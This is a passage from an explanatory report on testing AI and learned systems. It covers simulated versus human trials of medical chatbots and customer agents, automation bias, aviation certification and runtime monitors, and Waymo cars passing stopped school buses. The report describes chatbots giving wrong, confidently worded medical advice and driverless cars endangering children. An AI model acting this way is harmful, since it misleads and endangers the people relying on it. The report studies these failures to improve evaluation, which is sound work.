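A developer choosing between two versions may need only a ranking, but someone deciding whether to let the robot near patients needs to know how often it fails. A high correlation between simulated and real success rates doesn't provide that. Suppose four controllers have real success rates of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and a simulator gives them 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The ranking is perfect and the correlation is exactly 1, yet the simulator overstates the best controller's success rate by 10 points and the worst controller's by 40.

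The Bradley–Terry model has the same limitation. It uses only differences between abilities, so adding the same amount to every θ leaves its predictions unchanged, and seven excellent controllers could produce the same table as seven terrible ones.

High simulated scores can also hide large differences in real performance. Jain and colleagues ran their controllers on LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark, and nearly all succeeded 90% to 95% of the time. On real robots, the same controllers ranged from poor to good.

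Paired trials can turn a simulated score into an estimate of the real success rate, but the rule of three still applies. Suppose a robot succeeds in all 60 real trials and in the simulated copies of those trials. The correction is zero, so the estimated failure rate is whatever the simulator gives, perhaps one in a million. But 60 matching pairs can't rule out that the real robot fails in up to 5% of the cases where the simulated one succeeds, and running more simulations wouldn't lower that limit.

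## What does testing with people show that automated tests miss?

When a system gives advice, the outcome also depends on the person using it, who decides what to tell it, which of its suggestions to believe and what to do next. Automated tests usually leave this person out, giving the system a complete question and marking its answer.

### Ten medical scenarios and 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial published by Bean, Payne and colleagues in February 2026, measured how much the person using an LLM affects the result. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They revised each one until they agreed on the best course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain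 the symptoms.

The participants were 1,298 adults in the UK, chosen to resemble the national population. Each played the patient in one or two scenarios, picked a course of action and named the conditions behind that choice. They were randomly assigned to one of four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

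The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios and the same questions, with nobody in between.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and picked the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and picked the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group picked the right action about as often as these participants, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which works out to roughly 45% of cases.

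An answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition. This rule favours long lists, and participants using a model named only 1.33 conditions on average, so it may exaggerate the gap between the models and their users. But the same rule applied to the control group.

### Where the right answer got lost

The score fell by about 26 percentage points from the full scenario to the conversation, and by at least 34 more from the conversation to the participant's final answer.

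The first loss came partly from what people left out. Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen conversations, and in 16 of them the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. A doctor would have asked for the rest, but only 7 of those 16 participants mentioned further symptoms later.

The models also made mistakes. In two cases, a model started with a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more details. In two others, a model focused on a single unimportant term, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency line in the same conversation.

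Small changes in wording could also reverse the advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages, but a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) quotes a message that mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o replied that it might be a migraine or tension headache. A benchmark that words each case only one way can't show how the advice changes with the wording.

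The second loss occurred when participants chose among the model's suggestions. The model suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final answers were only slightly better, with 38.7% of the conditions they listed being correct. When asked to explain their choices, two participants seemed to have treated the model like a person, and one said that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

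### Why simulated patients didn't predict it

Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without people would have revealed the same problem. They selected 236 medical exam questions on the same health conditions. On some topics, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions, while the people using it got fewer than 20% of their answers right.

They then replaced each participant with a language model that read the scenario, played the patient and consulted the same three models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations and picked the right action in 57.3%, both well above the real participants' rates.

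The simulated patients' results also followed a different pattern from real people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right course of action in all ten conversations or the wrong one in all ten, whereas real people varied. The researchers fitted a line to predict human scores from simulated ones. A slope of 1 would mean that if simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, people would too. For the course of action, the slopes for the three models were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20, and for conditions they were zero or slightly negative. The slopes have wide margins of error because there were only ten scenarios per model, but a useful substitute for people should have done better.

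A simulated patient probably fails as a substitute for a real person because it reads the scenario as a language model would. It can pick out the relevant symptoms and describe them in words that another model recognises.

The human participants were acting too. They were healthy, earned £2.25 each and had nothing at stake, so a frightened patient might write more or less carefully than they did. The models also date from 2024.

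### Newer systems and other users

There is less evidence on newer systems, and most of it concerns slightly different questions. In the largest study, Google's *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), 13,917 Fitbit app users described their own symptoms to one of five agents, assigned at random. One agent let the user lead the conversation, and the other four asked follow-up questions or kept the conversation going for a set number of turns. Those four averaged 27.57% higher accuracy. A case counted as accurate if the right diagnosis was among the agent's first five suggestions. This suggests that developers can reduce the first loss by having the system interview the user.

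The study provides little evidence about the second loss because it scored the agent's list, not what the user concluded or did. It also had no comparison group without AI. The agent that let users lead ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an old model by 2026. Google also found that its agent's lists were more accurate than clinicians' lists on 517 cases, but the clinicians had only the transcript and couldn't ask their own questions.

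Trained users may lose much less. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, students with a language model put the right diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for students without one. Medical students know which findings to report and can often recognise the right answer when they see it.

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) tested five 2026 models without human users. They gave the models 17 medical scenarios, both as exam questions and as messages written in a patient's style. They were responding to a study in which ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. That study made the model answer A, B, C or D and didn't let it ask questions, which is not how people use a chatbot. Patient-style messages fix that problem, but they can't show what a person does after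 reading the reply.

A Chinese trial comes closer to repeating the Oxford one. According to its registry entry, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, the trial finished in July 2025 and enrolled 6,360 people, who used either DeepSeek or a search engine. Its results apparently haven't been published.

### Simulated customers

Tests of customer service agents also commonly use simulated users. In τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, one language model plays a customer who wants to change a flight or return an order. Another plays the agent, and a program then checks whether the company's database ends up as it should.

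In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer. Together, these people covered all 165 tasks three times with the same agent, and the researchers compared the results with those from 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching up to 77.8%.

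In the transcripts, people sent short messages in 29.0% of their turns, while GPT-4o did so in 1.0% when simulating a customer. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people. A simulated customer may open with a full name, an email address and an order number, while a person says they need help with a return and waits to be asked for details. The agent therefore faces fewer vague requests and annoyed customers in simulated tests than it will in service.

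Four simulators trained to imitate people gave lower success rates than real people did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators having trouble following the task instructions, so the lower rates were not a sign of greater realism. Telling another simulator how people behave made it more like them in some ways but less like them overall.

A simulator can also make an agent look worse than it is. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran 18 of the shopping tasks with people in four countries, after sorting the tasks into six levels by how often GPT-4o succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer.

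| Success with the simulated customer | Success with people in the United States |
| --- | --- |
| 0% (hardest tasks) | 30.8% |
| 60% | 39.0% |
| Average of all six levels | |
| 50% | 45.2% |

The averages differ by only about 5 points because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Level by level, the typical gap was 15 points.

Some of the error on the hardest tasks may be luck. An agent that succeeds at a task 30% of the time will still fail five times in a row about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), which would have put the task in the 0% group. New runs would probably make such a task look easier. But luck doesn't explain the 60% group. GPT-4o averaged about 68% over all the shopping tasks, so tasks picked for scoring 60% should have scored slightly higher when run again, but with people they fell to 39%. Each level had only three tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain.

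The average also hid differences between groups of users, which a test with one simulated customer would have missed. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over in these two groups, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second rate is based on only 22 people.

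### When people ask the benchmark's questions

The clearest way to isolate the user's effect is to use the same questions as an automated test. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) took 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a standard benchmark. People answered the questions after talking to a chatbot and were paid a small bonus for correct answers.

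GPT-4o beat the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b by 25 points when the models were tested without users. The gap shrank to 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot, and to 5 when they first tried the question themselves. A company that chose between the two models on benchmark scores alone would expect a far larger benefit from GPT-4o than its users would get.

Only 34% of conversations went the way a benchmark assumes, with the person passing on the question almost word for word, the model answering and the person submitting that answer. The researchers looked at questions that GPT-4o always got right by itself but that people using it got wrong. In 64% of those conversations, the model never gave the right answer, often because the person left out a number or asked a related but different question. Here, the errors arose mainly when people put the question to the model. In the medical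 trial, more of them arose after the model answered, perhaps because choosing among several diagnoses is harder than copying the letter of an answer.

Users repaired some errors as well. With Llama, people did better than the model alone on 44% of questions and worse on 39%.

The chatbot led people who had first answered without help to correct 54% of their wrong answers and change 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. The net effect depends on how much they already knew. At those rates, someone who gets 60 of 100 questions right alone would lose 6 right answers and gain about 22, while someone who gets 90 right would lose 9 and gain about 5. The chatbot would lower the scores of people who are right more than about 84% of the time on their own, although experts probably wouldn't be misled as often as the average participant.

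ChatBench can also improve simulated users. Chang and colleagues trained one on real conversations and tested it on new questions. With GPT-4o, the correlation between the simulated user's accuracy and people's accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.63. This makes the simulator more useful for choosing which questions to test with people, but it still fails to predict much of the variation in their accuracy.

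### Programmers who felt faster

Asking users whether a system helps them would be much cheaper. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested how reliable such answers are. Becker, Rush and colleagues describe the trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers worked through 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools.

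Beforehand, the experienced programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After doing the work themselves, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. The tasks on which they could use AI actually took 19% longer, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

The slowdown finding is out of date. In February 2026, METR reported on a larger experiment begun in August 2025. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered these figures unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Those were probably the tasks on which AI helps most, so the true saving was likely larger. The time records were also hard to interpret when programmers ran several agents at once.

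The later experiment shows that a randomized trial gets harder to run as people come to rely on the system being tested. It measured newer tools, so it doesn't confirm the programmers' first impressions of the older ones.

People's impressions of quality are also unreliable. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople gave medical answers from three chatbots almost equal ratings, while five physicians found clear differences in accuracy and potential harm. Simulated users are even less reliable judges. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 rated the customer service agent more generously than people did on most aspects of the conversation, especially how human it seemed.

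### Why a human backup misses errors

A human backup helps only if the person notices the system's mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of omission, when a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, when a person follows a wrong instruction from the system despite evidence against it.

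In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students fly a simulated aircraft and watch its gauges, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to mention, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though they knew the gauges were always correct.

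Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who classified breast scans alongside suggestions they were told came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level classified about 80% of scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right and the most experienced 46%.

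People are also more likely to miss errors when they are rare, even if they don't trust the system too much. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for objects in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. A person who has found nothing in the last fifty images stops searching each image sooner. Improving a system can therefore make the person checking it more likely to miss the remaining errors, because each one comes after a longer run of correct work.

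System C from the first section sent its reviewer 40 tasks, of which 24 were faulty. Faults that frequent make it easy for a reviewer to stay alert. Reviewing a system that fails once in a hundred tasks is much duller, and safety pilots and test drivers also have only seconds to react.

This makes backups slow to test. At that rate, a tester needs about 10,000 reviewed tasks to see how a reviewer handles 100 natural errors. Planting extra errors saves time, but it also keeps the reviewer more alert than they would be in service, so the measured catch rate will probably be too high.

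People also sometimes ignore good advice. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI alone. A trial of a human backup therefore has to count the correct outputs the person overruled as well as the errors the person let through.

### What a sound human trial needs

A trial with people needs a comparison group that uses whatever people would otherwise use instead of the system. If Bean and colleagues had tested only the three chatbot groups, they would have learned that people using the chatbots did worse than the models alone, but not that people did at least as well with a search engine.

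Testers have to assign the system at random, because people who choose an AI tool for themselves may be younger, more skilled or more enthusiastic than those who don't, and any of these could account for a difference in results. Dropouts can undo the randomisation later, so the tester should count them in each group. In the medical trial, between 20 and 30 people left each group after starting, with no sign that the chatbots caused them to leave. In METR's second experiment, programmers caused a similar problem by holding back some tasks before randomisation began.

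The participants should resemble the people who will use the system, so medical students can't stand in for patients. Each important group should also have enough participants to report its results separately, because an average over all Americans doesn't measure how well the agent works for older speakers of a dialect it handles badly.

Before the trial starts, the tester should choose an outcome to measure other than the user's opinion. An automatic score isn't necessarily a good one. When Zhou and colleagues asked people about their τ-bench conversations, participants judged 70.6% of the conversations officially scored as failures to be successful, and 33% of those scored as successes to be partly successful at best. Some participants may have been wrong, since a customer can't see the database. But the scoring program can't distinguish a proper refusal from a failure, so somebody has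 to examine the cases where the participant's rating and the official score disagree.

Finally, the trial must be large enough. It needs about 385 independent responses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% correct, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 50% to 45% takes about 1,560. With 600 responses per group, the medical trial could easily detect the chatbots' harm to diagnoses, but it could have missed an improvement of a few percentage points in people's decisions about what to do.

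## How is independent testing built into aircraft and road vehicles?

An aviation authority must approve an airliner's design before it can carry passengers, and the software standard used for that approval lists checks that someone other than the author of the work being checked must make. US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator mostly steps in once they are on the road. Both arrangements developed around handwritten software, and regulators are now adapting them to learned systems.

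### A second person for critical checks

Aviation authorities accept the standard DO-178C as a way to show that aircraft software is fit to fly. RTCA, a US standards organisation, published it in 2011, and Europe uses the same text as ED-12C. The software's level depends on the worst effect its failure could have. Each level has a list of objectives, such as confirming that the code meets its requirements, and some of these require independence.

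| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |

Independence here means that the person checking an item did not write it. This is much weaker than IEEE's classical form of independence, since the checker may sit next to the author and report to the same manager. Quality assurance staff must also have the authority to get problems corrected. The aviation regulator, or people acting for it, reviews the records.

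Engineers turn each requirement for the aircraft into software requirements, then into more detailed ones, and finally into code. A reviewer should be able to trace every piece of code back to a requirement and every requirement forward to a test. Testers then measure how much of the code their tests ran.

At level A, tests have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the software allows reverse thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. Three tests are enough. In the first, both conditions are true, and reverse thrust engages. In the other two, only one condition is false, a different one each time, and reverse thrust stays off.

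This method works badly for a neural network. The network's code is mostly a few loops that multiply and add, and its behaviour comes from the weights those loops read. A single camera image can exercise nearly every line of code, so a test can reach close to 100% coverage while revealing almost nothing. Tracing doesn't work either, because nobody can say which requirement a particular weight serves.

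The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a learned component's training data as, in effect, its specification. That specification is always incomplete because no one can collect every combination of inputs. Mathematical proofs about learned components cover only narrow kinds of disturbance and don't scale to large networks, so engineers have to rely on testing.

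Proofs are possible for some small networks. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues examined 45 networks of 300 neurons each, developed for a drone version of ACAS X, the collision-avoidance system in the earlier stress tests. They proved, for example, that one network would never advise a turn when the other aircraft was far enough away. They also found an input for which another desired property did not hold. A network that recognises runways from camera images is far too large for this approach.

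### European and US guidance on machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has tried to fill the gap with what it calls learning assurance. Its 2024 concept paper sets objectives for steps that DO-178C does not cover. The developer defines the operating conditions, shows that the data represent them, keeps the test data separate from the training data, and checks that the trained model behaves the same way on the aircraft's computer. The paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them and that learn from labelled or unlabelled data. It leaves out learning by trial and error, the method used to train many learned flight controllers. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed specifications for AI trustworthiness.

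In 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, a plan that sets no binding rules. It distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. Learning AI is harder to approve because its test results go out of date as it changes. The FAA plans to start with low-risk uses and rely on industry standards where it can. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, took on writing a detailed standard for both regions.

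### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to examine every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to make findings on its behalf. This may make its checks less independent in practice.

The 737 MAX had a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the wing at too steep an angle to the airflow. MCAS was written by hand, not learned, and it did what its specification required. But it relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings triggered it repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

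During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the tail's stabiliser in one activation, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a review by ten aviation authorities, concluded that the FAA did not know enough about MCAS to assess it independently. The US transportation department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans, including the one that covered MCAS, to Boeing's authorised staff.

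Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted activation within about four seconds. A House of Representatives investigation (2020) found that one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to do so in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. The FAA never received that finding. In a 2016 Boeing survey obtained by the investigators, 39% of the authorised employees who responded reported undue pressure.

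The simulator trials were also too easy. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor failure that caused it. On the two flights, that failure also set off several other warnings, so the crews faced a much more confusing cockpit than the test pilots had.

Not everyone blamed delegation itself. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary reported in 2020 that the certification system was effective and that the FAA had followed it. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone at the FAA could, but their knowledge can't keep people safe if they aren't free to report problems. In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but tightened it, requiring the FAA to approve the individual employees who do the delegated work and prohibiting managers from interfering with them.

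### A simple guard for a complicated controller

A runtime monitor reduces how much engineers have to prove about a learned controller. The controller proposes a command. The monitor, a simpler component that engineers can verify by ordinary methods, predicts whether the aircraft would still be safe after following it. If not, the system switches to a backup controller. An industry standard, ASTM F3269, describes this arrangement for aircraft.

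Consider a monitor that stops an aircraft from hitting the ground. If the aircraft is descending at speed v, the backup takes t seconds to react, and it can then slow the descent at a rate a, the height lost before the aircraft levels off is

h = v × t + v² / (2a)

An aircraft descending at 50 metres per second that takes half a second to react, then slows its descent at 20 metres per second squared, loses 25 + 62.5 = 87.5 metres before it levels out. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the aircraft drops another 5 metres between checks, and the altimeter may be wrong by, say, 10 metres. With these margins added, the backup has to take over at about 103 metres, or slightly higher if the next command could steepen the dive.

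If those figures are right and the backup works, the learned controller can't fly the aircraft into flat ground, however badly it performs. The evidence for that claim has to cover the monitor, the switch, the backup and the sensors they use, but it doesn't have to include billions of failure-free hours from the controller.

The guarantee covers only the listed dangers. This monitor wouldn't prevent a collision with another aircraft, and it would fail if its altitude reading were wrong, much as a wrong sensor reading made MCAS activate when it shouldn't have. If the boundary is too cautious, the backup will take over so often that the learned controller can't do its job.

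A car at parking speed has an easier backup than an aircraft in flight, because the car can just stop. *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (Esen and Liao, 2023) describes a simulated self-parking car limited to 2.8 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by at least 7 metres per second squared. Once the brakes are fully on, the car stops within 2.8² / (2 × 7) = 0.56 metres.

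The main difficulty in the car park is deciding when to stop. The car's learned object detector usually failed to recognise animals, which its training images didn't include. A monitor compared the detector's output with a separate estimate of depth and motion. When the two disagreed, the monitor raised the risk level and another component stopped the car. Esen and Liao don't report how often the system missed animals or stopped unnecessarily, so it is hard to judge how well it worked. The depth and motion estimate also comes from a neural network and is not always precise, so this monitor is more complex and harder to verify than the height monitor.

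The National Academies warn of the same problem in monitors that check whether a vehicle is inside its approved conditions. A car approved only for motorways in good weather may use a learned component to detect fog, and if that component misses the fog, the car may keep driving when it shouldn't. Detecting unfamiliar objects is unreliable too. A network learns only the features it needs for its training task, so it may fail to distinguish a new kind of object from a familiar one.

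### The X-62A

The X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 fighter flown by the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California, combines several of these protections. Its computers can make it fly like other aircraft or give control to experimental software, with safety pilots on board. If the software exceeds set limits, the aircraft automatically returns control to the safety pilot.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, used the X-62A aircraft to test learned controllers for close air combat. The controllers first flew in simulation, where one beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in 2020. In that contest, the controller had perfect information about its opponent's position, which it would not have in a real aircraft. Learned controllers first flew the X-62A in December 2022, against simulated opponents. The team found no major problems, but the results differed from those in simulation. By September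 2023, the X-62A was flying against a real F-16 with a human pilot, first in defensive and then in offensive manoeuvres, as close as 2,000 feet apart.

DARPA reported 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over this period. It said the safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights. But even if all 21 flights had gone without a takeover, that would be compatible with a takeover rate of up to 13% per flight, and the flights did not all test the same version of the software.

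The safety pilots were test pilots who expected trouble, so they were probably better backups than someone supervising a routine flight. The trials were somewhat independent, since contractors built the controllers and the Air Force flew them. But DARPA both ran the program and chose which results to publish, and it did not say who won the dogfights.

### Who approves a car?

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that an EU authority must test and approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, while a US manufacturer itself certifies that its vehicles meet the federal standards. The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can investigate defects later. The United States has no federal standard written specifically for automated driving.

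The European Commission requires approval authorities, or the technical services they designate, to assess an automated driving system against a detailed specification. The manufacturer usually pays the technical service, so the assessor can have the expertise and separate management that IEEE describes but still lack full financial independence.

Approval before sale can find a fault before it hurts anyone, but an authority has limited time and sees few of the situations that a fleet will meet in service. The US approach produces more evidence from real roads, but a fault may be found only after it has hurt someone. Consumer Reports (2026), the US consumer group, wants the US system to include independent assessment so that manufacturers' safety arguments don't become "unreviewed self-attestations".

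### Harm without a malfunction

The car industry added ISO 21448 to ISO 26262 because the older standard didn't fully cover the safety of automated driving in operation (Frischknecht-Gruber, Ricchiuto and colleagues, 2023, *Ensuring Safety in Highly Automated Vehicles*).

Under ISO 21448, harm results when a condition exposes a weakness in the design. In the simulated car park, the weakness was an object detector trained without any examples of animals, and the condition was an animal in front of the car. The developer could retrain the detector, add a monitor or restrict where the car may drive. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops paying attention because the car steers itself.

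The road vehicle standard ISO 21448 divides driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers can test a known hazardous situation and repeat the test after each change. Unknown hazardous situations are harder to test because developers must first find them, through long road trials and searches for failures. Developers try to reduce both groups until the remaining risk is acceptable. No test can show how many unknown hazards are left, so someone has to judge when to stop looking.

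UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, organises that judgement as a safety case, in which each claim about safety needs evidence and an argument that connects the two. For example, a developer might claim that its car stays stopped for a school bus until the bus folds away its stop sign. The evidence could include trials with real buses and records of encounters on the road. An assessor would ask whether those trials included a bus partly hidden by traffic, or a remote worker who gives the car a wrong answer.

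UL 4600 calls for an independent assessor as well as the developer's own audit. The assessor may work for the same company if sufficiently separate from the team that built the system, which IEEE would call internal independence. The standard sets no pass mark for driving. It asks the developer to keep measuring whether each claim holds in service, so if a car drives past a stopped school bus, the developer should re-examine the argument that it wouldn't do so.

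### The UN regulation

In June 2026, the UN forum that writes vehicle rules voted for two closely matched texts on automated driving. One is a global technical regulation, which countries can adapt to either self-certification or prior approval. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicles and recognise each other's approvals.

By December 2026, neither text had changed what a US manufacturer must do. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country decides through its own procedures whether to adopt the global regulation. Sidley's lawyers thought the United States would almost certainly not copy it into law.

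Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force either. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gave countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had earlier reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month.

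The two texts require much the same from a manufacturer:

- An audited safety management system that covers the vehicle from development to the end of its service.
- Evidence from simulation, track tests and real roads, with proof that the simulations are credible.
- A safety case for the stated operating conditions.
- Monitoring and reporting of safety problems after release.
- An onboard recorder for safety-related data.

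Authorities can examine this evidence and ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests. The system must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver, but the texts set no numerical threshold for this. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explains that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and reporting than on tests with a pass mark.

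This has advantages for learned systems, because a fixed set of track tests would be easy to prepare for and would cover little of what happens on a road. But without a pass mark, much depends on how demanding the authority is. Consumer Reports argues that a comparison with a hypothetical human driver isn't enough without objective criteria. It also wants reports to include the distance driven, because crash rates can't be calculated without it.

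Switzerland asked whether certain powers in Regulation No. 185 would extend to the authorities of countries that accept another country's approval. The United Kingdom replied that only the authority granting the approval has those powers. Under mutual recognition, one lenient authority could therefore lower the standard of checking in every country that accepts its approvals. The forum has been drafting guidance to help authorities interpret the rules in the same way.

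### School buses and Waymo

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities, including Austin, Texas. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights to load or unload children. Cameras on Austin's school buses record vehicles that don't stop, so they became an independent test of whether Waymo's cars obey this law.

In the first widely reported incident, in Atlanta, a Waymo car came out of a side street, passed in front of a stopped bus near children getting off, and turned left around it. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 in response to media reports, according to its opening summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The incident also led Austin's school district to review its own footage, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*.

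Through its monitoring, Waymo had also found a case from 22 September, in which a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which Waymo filled in itself, the company said the fault affected only software released from 20 August until the corrected release of 5 November. But Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's schools had recorded violations since May, so part of the problem may be older.

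On 5 November, Waymo wrote to the Austin school district that updates were in place to solve the problem. The district's reply, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), is dated 20 November and lists 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five occurred after Waymo's letter. In one of these, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Some of the five may have involved cars with the old software, because Waymo didn't finish updating the fleet until 17 November.

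The district asked Waymo to stop driving during school travel hours. Waymo instead filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, after they had all received the update. That month it also tested its software with the district's buses, as Ekbatani (2026) reports in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations. The five new ones came in roughly five weeks of term, when the old rate would have produced seven or eight. The update clearly hadn't solved the problem, and though it may have helped, a difference that small could easily be chance.

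One of the January incidents shows why tests of an automated system should include the people who assist it. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings about a morning pickup on 12 January. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. A test of the driving software alone could have recorded the stop as a success.

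Five human drivers passed the same bus, which gives some support to Waymo's claim that its cars are safer around school buses than people are. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports this claim, along with Waymo's statement that none of the incidents had caused a collision. But the comparison requires knowing how often Waymo cars and human drivers each met a stopped bus, and the district's counts don't include this. Federal incident reports wouldn't have supplied these numbers either, because the US reporting order that Consumer Reports describes covers crashes.

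The NTSB later added an incident from 25 March to its investigation. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the recall had fixed the defect. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA said that most of the incidents happened after Waymo completed the update. This is hard to reconcile with the district's 19 violations by 20 November, so NHTSA may be counting a different set of cases.

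Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March, as St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. The period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and the police act on it, so the lack of citations may not reflect a real improvement.

The school district had nearly every kind of independence that IEEE asks for. It didn't build the cars, Waymo didn't pay it, and it chose what to publish. It could prove that a car had passed a bus, but it couldn't find out why, because the explanation lay in Waymo's software and its exchanges with remote workers. Federal investigators can ask Waymo for records of both. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the NTSB's final report 12 to 24 months after its investigation began in January 2026.

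## How is independent testing built into medical AI?

A hospital can check an AI warning tool by comparing what the tool did with the hospital's own records, much as Austin's school district checked Waymo. Device regulators mostly deal with manufacturers, so much of this checking falls to hospitals. The best-documented case is the Epic sepsis model.

### The Epic sepsis model

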